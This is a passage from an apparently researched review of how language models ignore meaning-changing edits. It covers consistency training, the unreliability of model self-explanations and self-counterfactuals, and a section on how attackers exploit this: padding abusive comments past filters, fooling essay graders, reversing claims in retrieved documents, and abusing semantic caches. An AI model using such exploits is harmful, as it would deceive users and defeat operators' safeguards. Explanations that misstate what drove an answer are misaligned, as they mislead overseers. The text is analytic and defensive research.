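At *β* = 1, the target is what the model already produces. ALiT increases *β* until some other token scores at least *αm* higher than the original top token, where *m* is the gap between the model's top two scores on the original question. The researchers set *α* to 1 and limited *β* to 20.

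For example, suppose a model gives "Madrid" 15 and "Paris" 9 on the original question, so *m* is 6. On the negated question, it gives "Madrid" 11 and "Paris" 10, so it repeats "Madrid". Negation lowered the score for "Madrid" by 4 and raised the score for "Paris" by 1. With *β* = 2.4, the target scores are 15 − 9.6 = 5.4 for "Madrid" and 9 + 2.4 = 11.4 for "Paris", which gives "Paris" the required lead of 6. If "Madrid" had started at 11, the same changes would have put "Paris" ahead by 3. The required lead would have been 2, so ALiT would have left the scores unchanged.

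The training then minimizes

KL(*p*_θ(· | *x*_neg) ‖ *p̃*) + *λ* *L*_orig.

Here *p*_θ is the trained model's probabilities for the negated question and *p̃* is the target scores converted into probabilities. *L*_orig penalizes changes to the model's answers on questions without negation, and *λ* is 4.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on one collection of factual questions, PopQA, and tested it on new PopQA questions and five other collections. They compared ALiT with three standard methods, to which they added the same *L*_orig penalty:

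- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give a substitute answer taken from another question of the same kind.
- *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the original answer.
- *Direct preference optimization* trains the model to prefer a substitute to the original answer.

| Method | Repeat rate, PopQA | Repeat rate, other five | New answer of the right kind, other five | Answer diversity, other five | General ability |
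|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42% | 53% | 97% | 80% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 3% | 15% | 98% | 76% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 13% | 99% | 39% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 0% | 11% | 58% | 84% | 78.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 0% | 1% | 53% | 84% | 77.4% |

Answer diversity is the share of answers in a category, such as cities, that differ from the most common answer. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions.

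Unlikelihood training and direct preference optimization almost eliminated repeated answers on PopQA, but over 40% of their new answers on the other collections were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one. Supervised fine-tuning produced answers of the right kind, but very few different ones. Its diversity on PopQA was 8%, so a single answer made up about 92% of the responses in a typical category. That answer is wrong when the question rules it out. When the original answer was already the model's top answer under negation, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%.

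ALiT avoided both problems and lowered general ability by 0.4 points, a smaller drop than with any other method except unlikelihood training. However, its effect on favored answers is unclear. The paper reports that the share of changed answers reached 40% when the original answer was the favored one and 67% otherwise, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the overall shares of 85% and 97% in its main results.

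The researchers tested ALiT on one model and again did not check whether the new answers were true. They also did not test questions where a "not" leaves the answer unchanged, such as "What is the capital of Spain, if not Barcelona?" A model trained to change its answer whenever it sees a negation might get these wrong.

### Consistency training in newer models

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, which are small models, for a single task, so the trade-off may not hold for today's chat models. Researchers still train newer models for consistency but have mostly measured how the models respond to rewordings.

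Some of this work concerns *reward models*, which score the responses of other models so that developers can train those models to give better ones. A reward model that ignored a change of meaning could give the same score to correct medical advice and to a copy with the wrong dose. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model *R* on responses *y* to prompts *x*, each with a known score *s*. They also made a paraphrase *ỹ* of each response and minimized

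(*R(x, y)* − *s*)² + *α* (*R(x, y)* − *R(x, ỹ)*)².

The first term rewards accurate scores, and the second rewards similar scores for a response and its paraphrase. The researchers then tested how often the model preferred the better of two responses. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on conversations that they had edited without changing which response was better. But it fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the unedited conversations, and from 70.6% to 66.4% on a harder set with subtler differences.

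The new reward model's lower accuracy on unedited pairs could mean that it had become worse at noticing real differences. It could also mean that the model relied less on quirks of the test, which Wu and colleagues suspect partly explain the high scores of ordinary reward models. In the test's mathematics problems, for example, the better response always put its answer in a box. In a separate test, responses chosen with the new reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to meaning-altering edits, which they treat as a separate question.

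Training for agreement doesn't always make models less accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model when its answers to paraphrased questions were similar, without showing it any correct answers. A second model, used as a judge, rated 59% of the trained model's answers correct, compared with 52% after training on reference answers. The answers trained for similarity nevertheless shared fewer words with those references. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that training reward models to vary less across paraphrased instructions improved both their stability and accuracy.

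These gains don't show that the models still respond to changes in meaning, because average accuracy can rise while a model misses more one-word edits that change the meaning. *RoParQ* (2025), for instance, measures consistency as the spread of a model's accuracy across different wordings of the same questions, which cannot detect undersensitivity. No one appears to have published the repeat rate of a current chat model before and after consistency training. The 2022 trade-off is a reason to measure that rate, but it is not evidence that current models have the same trade-off.

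The risk depends partly on what developers train a model to ignore. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to answer as if an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about the user's opinion, were not in the prompt. If the added text also contained a new fact, the same training would teach the model to ignore that fact. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) addresses this by rewarding models separately for holding their position under social pressure and for following the evidence when it is reversed.

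*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models, training them on edits that make a response better or worse and on neutral pairs that they should score as ties. Adding the neutral pairs made the models more robust than training on the edits alone. *Position* (2026) proposes a more general training objective that can enforce many logical relations between answers, not only sameness. Developers could use it to require different answers to a question and its negation, but they would still need a reference judgment for each edit, which in fields such as medicine often requires an expert.

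## Why users cannot predict which changes a model will register

If users knew which changes a model ignores, they could check its answers in those cases and rely on the rest. Most users have seen only a few of a model's answers, though, and they generalize from them as they would from a person's. A pharmacist who correctly applies a rule about kidney function to one patient will probably apply it correctly to the next, but this inference is much weaker for a language model. The model's explanations and predictions of its own behavior only partly compensate for this weakness.

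### Generalizing from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the *human generalization function*. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

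For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, which is sensible when one question is about a sitcom and the other about arithmetic. The revisions they did make followed consistent patterns. A BERT model trained on the survey predicted whether someone would revise an estimate with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These consistent expectations can still be wrong. In one example, people saw Llama 2 70B correctly identify which position a soccer player held after a series of swaps. They became more confident that it would correctly answer a second question with nearly the same wording but different starting positions, but it got the second question wrong.

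Such misjudgments can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Let *h(x | f)* be the share of a user's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and let *t(x, f(x))* be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. The model's accuracy in use is then

Σₓ *h(x | f)* *t(x, f(x))*.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets correct answers. If the same user assumes the second model can do all three subjects and asks it equally many questions on each, a third of its answers are wrong.

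Vafa and colleagues tested eight models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe about a model after seeing one of its answers. If people give the model a chance *b* of being right, it scores *b* when it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where a larger *α* represents a more cautious user. The researchers rescaled the average score so that the maximum is 1. For users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392.

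The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, but a difference of 0.013 across 500 sampled pairs is weak support for this. The similarity between the models is more striking. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. A score near 0.38 implies that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. All eight models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed with experience of newer ones.

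A model's success on a familiar question can be a sign that it will do worse on an altered version. On Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, models did worse when they had memorized the original, but a user who had watched a model solve the original would expect it to do better.

### How much a rationale helps

A rationale could help if it revealed the rule behind an answer, so that the user could apply it to other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests this by measuring *counterfactual simulatability*, or how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

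In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was reasonable but misleading about how the model would answer the next question.

For each explanation, the researchers generated altered questions and kept the set *C\** for which a reader could infer an answer. If *h(x′)* is the answer that the reader expects and *o(x′)* is the model's actual answer, the explanation's *precision* is

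(1/|*C\**|) × the number of questions *x′* in *C\** for which *h(x′)* = *o(x′)*.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Precision barely correlated (0.01) with how convincing people found an explanation. Different people's ratings of convincingness correlated with each other at 0.39, so noise in the ratings does not explain the near-zero correlation. A reader therefore can't identify the more precise explanations by choosing the most convincing ones.

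These precision figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because readers might have guessed many of the answers without them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

| Edit to the question | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
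|---|---|---|
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% |
| Synonym or broader term | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Edits written freely by three language models | 53% | 53% |
| All edits | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With the explanations, participants made about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 overall, which could be due to chance. But their confidence in their ability to predict the model rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

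People's predictions were least accurate when a premise was changed, the kind of edit most like those that undersensitive models miss. They were less accurate than a coin toss, both with and without the explanation. One participant noted that the new question changed a condition the explanation relied on, so it was unclear what the model would answer. An explanation of the original answer need not mention the condition that someone later changes.

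### Stronger evidence in favor of explanations

Newer models' explanations do carry information about their behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two facts. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

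(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible points of improvement, or 30%. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A model's own explanation scored 2 to 4 points higher on this measure than one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

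The result is encouraging, but the readers were language models, which may use explanations better than people do. Even for them, the explanations achieved less than half of the possible improvement in prediction, and for 5–15% of explanations, all five readers predicted wrongly. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have expected the swap to make no difference.

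Reasoning that a model writes before answering can influence the answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps predict the model's other answers better than an explanation written afterward. Neither Chen, Zhong and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's study with human participants found a clear advantage. But *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a large advantage when three small models answered questions about a passage and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about it. Reasoning written beforehand raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18–24 percentage points, while explanations written afterward raised it by only 3–4.

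Much of that gain apparently came from facts about the passage that would help any reader predict a model's answer. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of the model's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, so only a smaller part of its value was specific to Llama.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also leave out what determined that answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is part of a line of research that plants a cue in the prompt to sway the answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that this method is becoming less useful because newer models follow such cues less often. Undersensitivity causes the reverse problem, in which the reasoning mentions a fact that did not affect the answer. The medication rationales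 that noted a patient's changed details and the programming rationales that changed while the code stayed the same would both lead a reader to think the model had registered the edit.

### Asking what would change the answer

A user could ask the model which change would alter its answer. If the model rates a patient as high-risk, a doctor might ask what would change the rating to low-risk, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would. The doctor can test this reply, called a *self-generated counterfactual*, by submitting the case with that blood pressure in a new conversation.

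Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models. In one task, each model judged from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers submitted all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly where each model's answer switched. They then asked the model to edit each case so that the model's answer would change.

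Without further instructions, an average of 97% of the edits worked, but they were often much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million. In 46% of these cases, it proposed the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This would change the answer, but it doesn't tell a user whether adding one bedroom would.

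When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change a model's answer, the share of successful edits on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The models usually made edits too small to affect their answers. This is the more dangerous error for users, because they would expect such a change to alter the model's output when it does not.

Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-point increase in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so the gains may occur mostly among smaller models.

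Kalyvas and colleagues also had models identify the reasons for their answers before writing an edit. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often. As with convincing explanations, the edits that looked better to people were less reliable evidence of what would change a model's answer.

### Counterfactuals in medicine

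Medical questions are harder because an edit has to be clinically plausible. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave each of six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered, the researchers picked a different answer option. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct, then answer the new version. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid.

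In one valid attempt, the question asked for a dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 50 kg patient. The correct dose was 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units, and the target was 3,000. MedGemma 27B doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. The researchers sorted the invalid attempts into four types:

- *Same direction*: the model gave its original answer to the edited case.
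- *Too dramatic*: the edit changed several details at once.
- *Circular*: the model asserted that the target was now correct without supporting it.
- *Format failure*: the software could not read the response.

MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, while the other five models averaged about 18%. Even MedGemma did much better on the original questions, answering 87.1% correctly.

The 25.3% figure probably understates how well models know what would change their answers, because the researchers chose the target answer without checking that a realistic edit could reach it. In the heparin question, for example, one of the other options was 30 units, which would be correct only for a patient weighing 1 kg. The judgments of whether edits were plausible may also be unreliable, because two of the tested models made them and no clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini judged 837 attempts,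 including many of its own edits, and MedGemma 27B judged the other 63.

A "same direction" failure does not always mean undersensitivity, either. GPT-4o mini tried to change the answer to a question about bowel disease by changing the patient from a 24-year-old man to a woman. It then kept its original answer, which was reasonable because the patient's sex did not affect which finding was most specific to the disease. The model's mistake was to propose an edit that should not have mattered. A doctor who asked what the diagnosis depended on would have formed a false idea of the model's reasoning, even though both answers were sound.

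### Asking the model to predict its own answer

Users can also describe an edit and ask the model whether its answer would change. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test such predictions in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, as one of nine tasks comparing a model's predictions about itself with its behavior. They show the model the original and edited prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer. Separately, they sample several answers to each prompt and record a change if the most common answer differs.

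Raw accuracy on this task can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that makes the same prediction for every question. A resulting *skill* score of 0 means the model predicts no better than this rule.

Models generally scored above zero but far below the maximum at predicting changes in their own answers, and some smaller models did better than several leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini in all 10. Both had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

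Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar error with a small programming task. It usually solved the task without a loop, and it predicted that a request to name three variables "for_", "while_" and "range_" would not change this. With the request added, all five of its programs used a loop. In these examples, models underestimated how much they would respond to edits that should not matter, which leaves open how well they can predict which meaning-altering edits they will ignore.

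Training can improve a model's predictions of which edits will change its answers. Zeng and colleagues had a second model propose edits to questions from about 100 datasets, recorded whether each edit changed the original model's answer, and rewarded the original model for predicting the result. Overall prediction skill improved in three families of open models, with some improvement on tasks outside the training. The trained models may have learned which edits tend to change language models' answers in general, rather than gaining insight into their own workings, but a correct prediction would be equally useful to a user either way.

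Submitting two versions of a question separately and comparing the answers is more reliable than showing the model both and asking it to predict whether its answers would differ. Neither method helps with a change the user hasn't thought of. If the two answers match, the user still needs a reference judgment to know whether they should have differed.

### What a tester can predict that a user cannot

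Users find it hard to predict how a model will respond to an edit, but the responses are not mostly random. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and found that Llama 3.3 70B's answers were stable except near the point where the answer switched. Of the edits that had failed to change its answer, 91.4% failed under every rewording.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sampling many answers from two models and calculating how well an ideal reader would do by always predicting the model's most common answer. On their measure of possible improvement, this reader would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% using the models' explanations. Most of the explanations' shortfall from 100% therefore reflects regular behavior that they did not describe.

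A tester with many samples can find some of these regularities. Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to about 40% of questions after they were negated, and Hou and colleagues found that most models were worse at withdrawing a drug warning than at giving one. A user with a single question can learn from these figures that the risk is substantial, but not whether the answer they received is one of the 40%.

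Even a tester can try every combination of facts on a model only when there are few facts to vary, as in the income task, which had two. A patient record with 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million possible combinations, so a tester has to choose which to try, and the resulting error rates may not apply to a patient unlike those in the sample.

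## How adversaries can exploit changes that a system ignores

An attacker can exploit undersensitivity by finding an input that gets the decision they want, then changing it in ways the system ignores. For example, if a grading program ignores the order of an essay's sentences, a student can submit the right sentences in any order and still get a good mark. This attacker needs the output to stay the same, whereas most research on attacks against models concerns attackers who need it to change.

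### Two ways past a comment filter

Suppose a website uses a model to block abusive comments. One user writes an insult, which the filter blocks, and misspells it until the filter lets it through. Another user starts with a polite comment that the filter accepts, then adds an insult, and the filter still accepts it. Both users get an abusive comment published, the first by exploiting oversensitivity and the second by exploiting undersensitivity. Chen and colleagues report that adding toxic words to comments succeeded almost every time, although they give no detailed results.

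An attacker who relies on undersensitivity may need little trial and error, because a system that ignores most changes will probably ignore the attacker's changes too. Defending against misspellings can help this attacker, since training a model to keep its output stable can make it miss changes in meaning.

The table applies the same idea to four kinds of system.

| System | What the attacker writes | Decision that stays the same | Change the system ignores | Consequence |
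|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay grader | An essay | The score | Missing words, scrambled order, false facts | A poor essay gets a good mark |
| Code checker | A piece of software | The verdict "safe" | An edit that creates a security flaw | Flawed code goes into use |
| Search or retrieval system | A document | The document's rank | A reversed claim | Readers receive the opposite of the original claim |
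| Semantic cache | An earlier question | Which stored answer the system returns | The difference between two questions | Another user receives the attacker's answer |

Most of these attackers need only ordinary access, such as being able to submit an essay, contribute code or publish a web page. Attacking a semantic cache requires an account on a service that shares stored answers between users.

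The evidence is strongest for caches, where researchers have carried out complete attacks in tests, including on commercial services. They have also fooled essay graders. The results on negation in retrieval show a weakness that an attacker might use, but not a working attack. None of the studies described here documents anyone using these weaknesses against real users.

### Essays that keep their score

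In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three grading models on essays by American high school students. Two of them, SkipFlow and MANN, were leading research models at the time, and the researchers built the third on BERT. All three agreed fairly well with human graders on ordinary essays.

To see which words earned the marks, the researchers used a method called *integrated gradients*, which divides a score among the words of the essay. If *F* is the grading model, *x* the essay in numerical form and *b* an empty essay, the contribution of part *i* is

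(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

This formula adds up how strongly the score responds to each part of the essay as the input changes gradually from the empty essay (*α* = 0) to the full one (*α* = 1). These contributions sum to the essay's score.

The researchers then deleted the words that contributed least. They could remove 40% of the words from essays graded by MANN while changing the score by less than 1%. When they removed a quarter of the words from essays graded by the BERT model, its agreement with human graders, measured on the original essays, stayed within 95% of the starting level. The shortened essays were no longer grammatical.

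Other changes had similarly small effects. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for MANN and 3% for the BERT model, and about half of the scores that changed went up. Adding a false statement to the start of one essay raised its SkipFlow score from 24 to 25 out of 30 and its BERT score from 21 to 22, while its MANN score stayed at 18.

Two experts in language testing compared a sample of the edited essays with the originals. They agreed that deletion, shuffling and false facts should have lowered the score. The graders were therefore undersensitive to these edits, and Singla and colleagues conclude that the graders treated an essay as little more than a collection of words.

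The same graders were also oversensitive. Adding three words to an essay could raise its score by half the full range, so a cheat could exploit either the changes the graders ignored or the ones they overreacted to.

The deletion test overstates what a student could gain. A student who can write a good essay has no reason to remove words from it, and choosing which words to remove required access to the grader's internal workings. A student is more likely to cheat by memorizing useful vocabulary and submitting it without an argument, or by inventing facts to support one.

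### Catching scrambled essays

Singla and colleagues also built a detector for such essays. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure an essay's *perplexity*, or how unexpected its wording is. A second program learns the usual range of perplexity from normal essays and flags any essay outside that range. The table shows how often the detector was right on essays for three of the questions.

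| Type of essay | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Normal | 99.1–99.6% |
| Shuffled | 98–100% |
| Some words replaced with similar ones | 80–83% |
| Computer-generated nonsense | 100% |

The main drawback is the time people would spend reading essays that the detector wrongly flags. At these rates, it would flag between 4,000 and 9,000 of every million normal essays. Reading those would take far less time than grading every essay by hand. But the table does not cover false facts, and perplexity is poorly suited to finding them, because a false statement can be fluent and use ordinary wording.

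In a small pilot the researchers ran with a major language-testing company, three experts and 20 paid test-takers tried to fool the company's working grader. The researchers' detectors caught about 92% of most kinds of attempt, including nonsense and repetition, but only 52% of attempts that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. Honest students also use bad grammar and repeat parts of the question, so a grader cannot simply reject answers that do. The paper reports how well the detectors worked but not how many attempts earned a higher mark.

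Singla and colleagues also cite press reports that a deployed grader in Utah gave students lower scores for using words relevant to the question and higher scores for including unrelated material. These reports suggest that the grader rewarded the wrong things, but they don't show that students exploited it. The tested models predate today's chat models, so we can't infer from their results how a grader built on a current model would respond.

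### Code with one missing check

A model that checks code for security flaws faces a similar problem, because a safe function and a dangerous one can be almost identical. Suppose a function copies a user's message into a space that holds 100 characters. A line that rejects longer messages makes the function safe. Without that line, an attacker could send a longer message and overwrite other data in the computer's memory.

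PrimeVul, a collection of known software flaws, pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. These pairs can be used to test whether a model notices the change that fixes a flaw. A model passes a pair only if it labels the original function "vulnerable" and the patched one "safe", so the score is a form of pair accuracy.

When a model wrongly gives the flawed and fixed versions of a program the same label, the security risk depends on which label it gives. If it labels both "safe", an attacker can remove the line that prevents the flaw without triggering a warning. If it labels both "vulnerable", the flawed version still triggers a warning, but programmers may start to ignore a tool that keeps warning them after they have fixed the problem. A repeat rate that combined the two cases would hide this difference.

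Even if researchers found that a model often labels both versions "safe", an attacker exploiting this weakness would still have to get the flawed code past the project's human reviewers and its other tests. Those checks are the obvious defense, but they take the time that an automatic checker was supposed to save.

### Documents that differ by a negation

Search engines rank documents by how well they match a query. Many chatbots also retrieve documents before answering, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the ranking ignores a "not", a document with the opposite meaning can take the place of the right one.

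*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests for this with 2,556 pairs of documents. In one pair, both documents describe how stainless steel replaced nickel in coins, but according to one this happened everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", while the other includes those countries. Each pair comes with two queries, one answered only in the first document and the other only in the second. A system passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

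Random ranking would pass 25% of the pairs, because it has a one-in-two chance on each query. A system that puts the same document first for both queries passes none, so a score well below 25% is a sign of undersensitivity. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer systems.

| System | Reads query and document together | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
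| all-mpnet-base-v2 | No | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | No | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | No | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Yes | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Yes | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 77.3% |

The systems that do not read the two texts together are *bi-encoders*. A bi-encoder turns every document into a vector in advance, turns the query into another vector, and ranks documents by how well the vectors match. This is fast enough for millions of documents, but it makes negation difficult. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the vectors for the two documents and *q*₁ and *q*₂ those for their queries. If the system compares vectors by their dot product, it passes only when

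*q*₁ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) > 0 and *q*₂ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) < 0.

The two documents share nearly all their words, and Weller and colleagues found that bi-encoders gave them nearly identical vectors. The difference *d*₁ − *d*₂ is therefore very small and may reflect something other than the negation. The queries are also similar, so both expressions tend to have the same sign, and the same document then ranks first for both queries.

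### Does a reversed claim lower a document's rank?

*NevIR* tests queries that distinguish the two documents in each pair. An attacker might instead copy a trusted page, reverse one claim and hope that the copy ranks as high as the original. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang et al., 2026) provides evidence on this from about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. In one pair, the original states that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, while the edited version states that it "often remains elevated".

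When the edit changed less than 2% of the document, two recent bi-encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Jina model, scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, respectively, close to the 50% expected from chance. BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, did so in 84%.

The rewriting may have removed words that matched the query, so these results don't show that BM25 understands negation. In *NevIR*, a similar word-counting method passed only 2% of pairs, because the query writers could not use words that appeared in just one of the documents. An attacker who kept the matching words could probably fool BM25 too.

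The bi-encoders' results are also not always errors. If someone asks what happens to white blood cells after an infection, both documents are relevant, and the query doesn't indicate which is true. Some edits were flawed. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of cases, and the other in 58%. Still, the study shows that reversing a claim does little to lower a document's rank in these systems, which would help someone spreading false information.

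Planted documents can change a chatbot's answers, but these attacks don't depend on the model ignoring a negation. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested an attack that adds one false document for each targeted question and presents the false answer as an update to the accepted one. The attack worked on small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, sometimes even when the false document was not ranked highest. In such an attack, the model repeats the false claim, so it is responding to the change in the document. However, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found cases where a model ignored misleading passages and gave the correct answer from its own knowledge.

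Weller and colleagues show a well-known real failure that involved no attacker. A Google Search result for what to do after a seizure listed actions such as holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The source, a University of Utah Health page, had listed them as things *not* to do.

### What better retrieval costs

The most accurate systems in the *NevIR* test also need the most computation, because a large model has to process the query together with the documents. Operators therefore usually have a lighter system select a few candidates, which the large model then reorders. The large model can't recover a document that the lighter system left out.

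Further training helps the systems that need less computation. After training on *NevIR*'s examples, the bi-encoder that van den Elsen and colleagues tested reached about 50%, and a model that processes the query and document together reached about 75%. But both became worse at ordinary searches. In one case, the trained bi-encoder ranked documents about other famous people above one containing the name in the query. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, improved on negation without this loss.

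Most of the improvement also did not carry over to queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Training on both kinds of example worked best, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to each test. *E-SENS* (2026) handles exclusions separately by working out what the user wants to avoid and lowering the scores of documents that match it. This requires extra computation for each query and can penalize a good document that mentions the excluded subject only in passing.

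### Questions that share a stored answer

Running a large language model is expensive, and many users ask similar questions. A *semantic cache* saves money by storing earlier answers and reusing them. It converts each question *p* into a vector *k_p* and finds the most similar stored question. If *c* is that question, the cache returns its answer when

sim(*k_p*, *k_c*) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the operator chooses. Otherwise it sends the new question to the model. A low threshold saves more money but makes it more likely that two questions with different meanings will share an answer.

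There may be no good similarity threshold for separating correct matches from incorrect ones. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that their scores overlap heavily. The Quora questions show why this could happen, since replacing "difference" with "sameness" changes the wording less than a harmless paraphrase does.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, derive a minimum for the share of reused answers that must be wrong:

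share of wrong hits ≥ 1 − (share of questions that the stored answer fits) / (share of questions that receive it).

If a stored answer is right for 2% of incoming questions but the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third (1 − 2/3) of those responses are wrong. This minimum follows from counting alone and applies even when nobody is attacking the cache.

Errors occur in ordinary use. *InstCache* (2024) tested GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, on real chatbot conversations. GPTCache reused answers for 22% of questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 18% at 0.95, but another model judged that some of the matched questions were not equivalent.

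A newer method, vCache, lets the operator set a maximum error rate *δ* instead of a fixed threshold. As *MVR-cache* (2026) explains, vCache estimates the probability that a stored answer is correct from its similarity score *s*:

P(correct | *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*s* − *t*))).

Here *t* is the similarity at which the answer has an even chance of being correct, and *γ* sets how quickly that probability rises with similarity. The cache estimates both from past data and sends the question to the model more often when uncertainty is higher.

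A cache with a strict error limit reuses few answers. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache with a 1% error limit reused answers for about 6.7% of chatbot questions and 0.4% of Quora questions. The paper's own method raised these figures to about 8.6% and 3.9%.

A 1% error limit can also seem safer than it is, because the rate is calculated over all responses, including new ones from the model. In one chatbot test, vCache had an error rate of 0.57% and reused answers for 6.7% of questions. If the paper counts errors over all responses, as vCache's guarantee does, about 9% of the *reused* answers were wrong.

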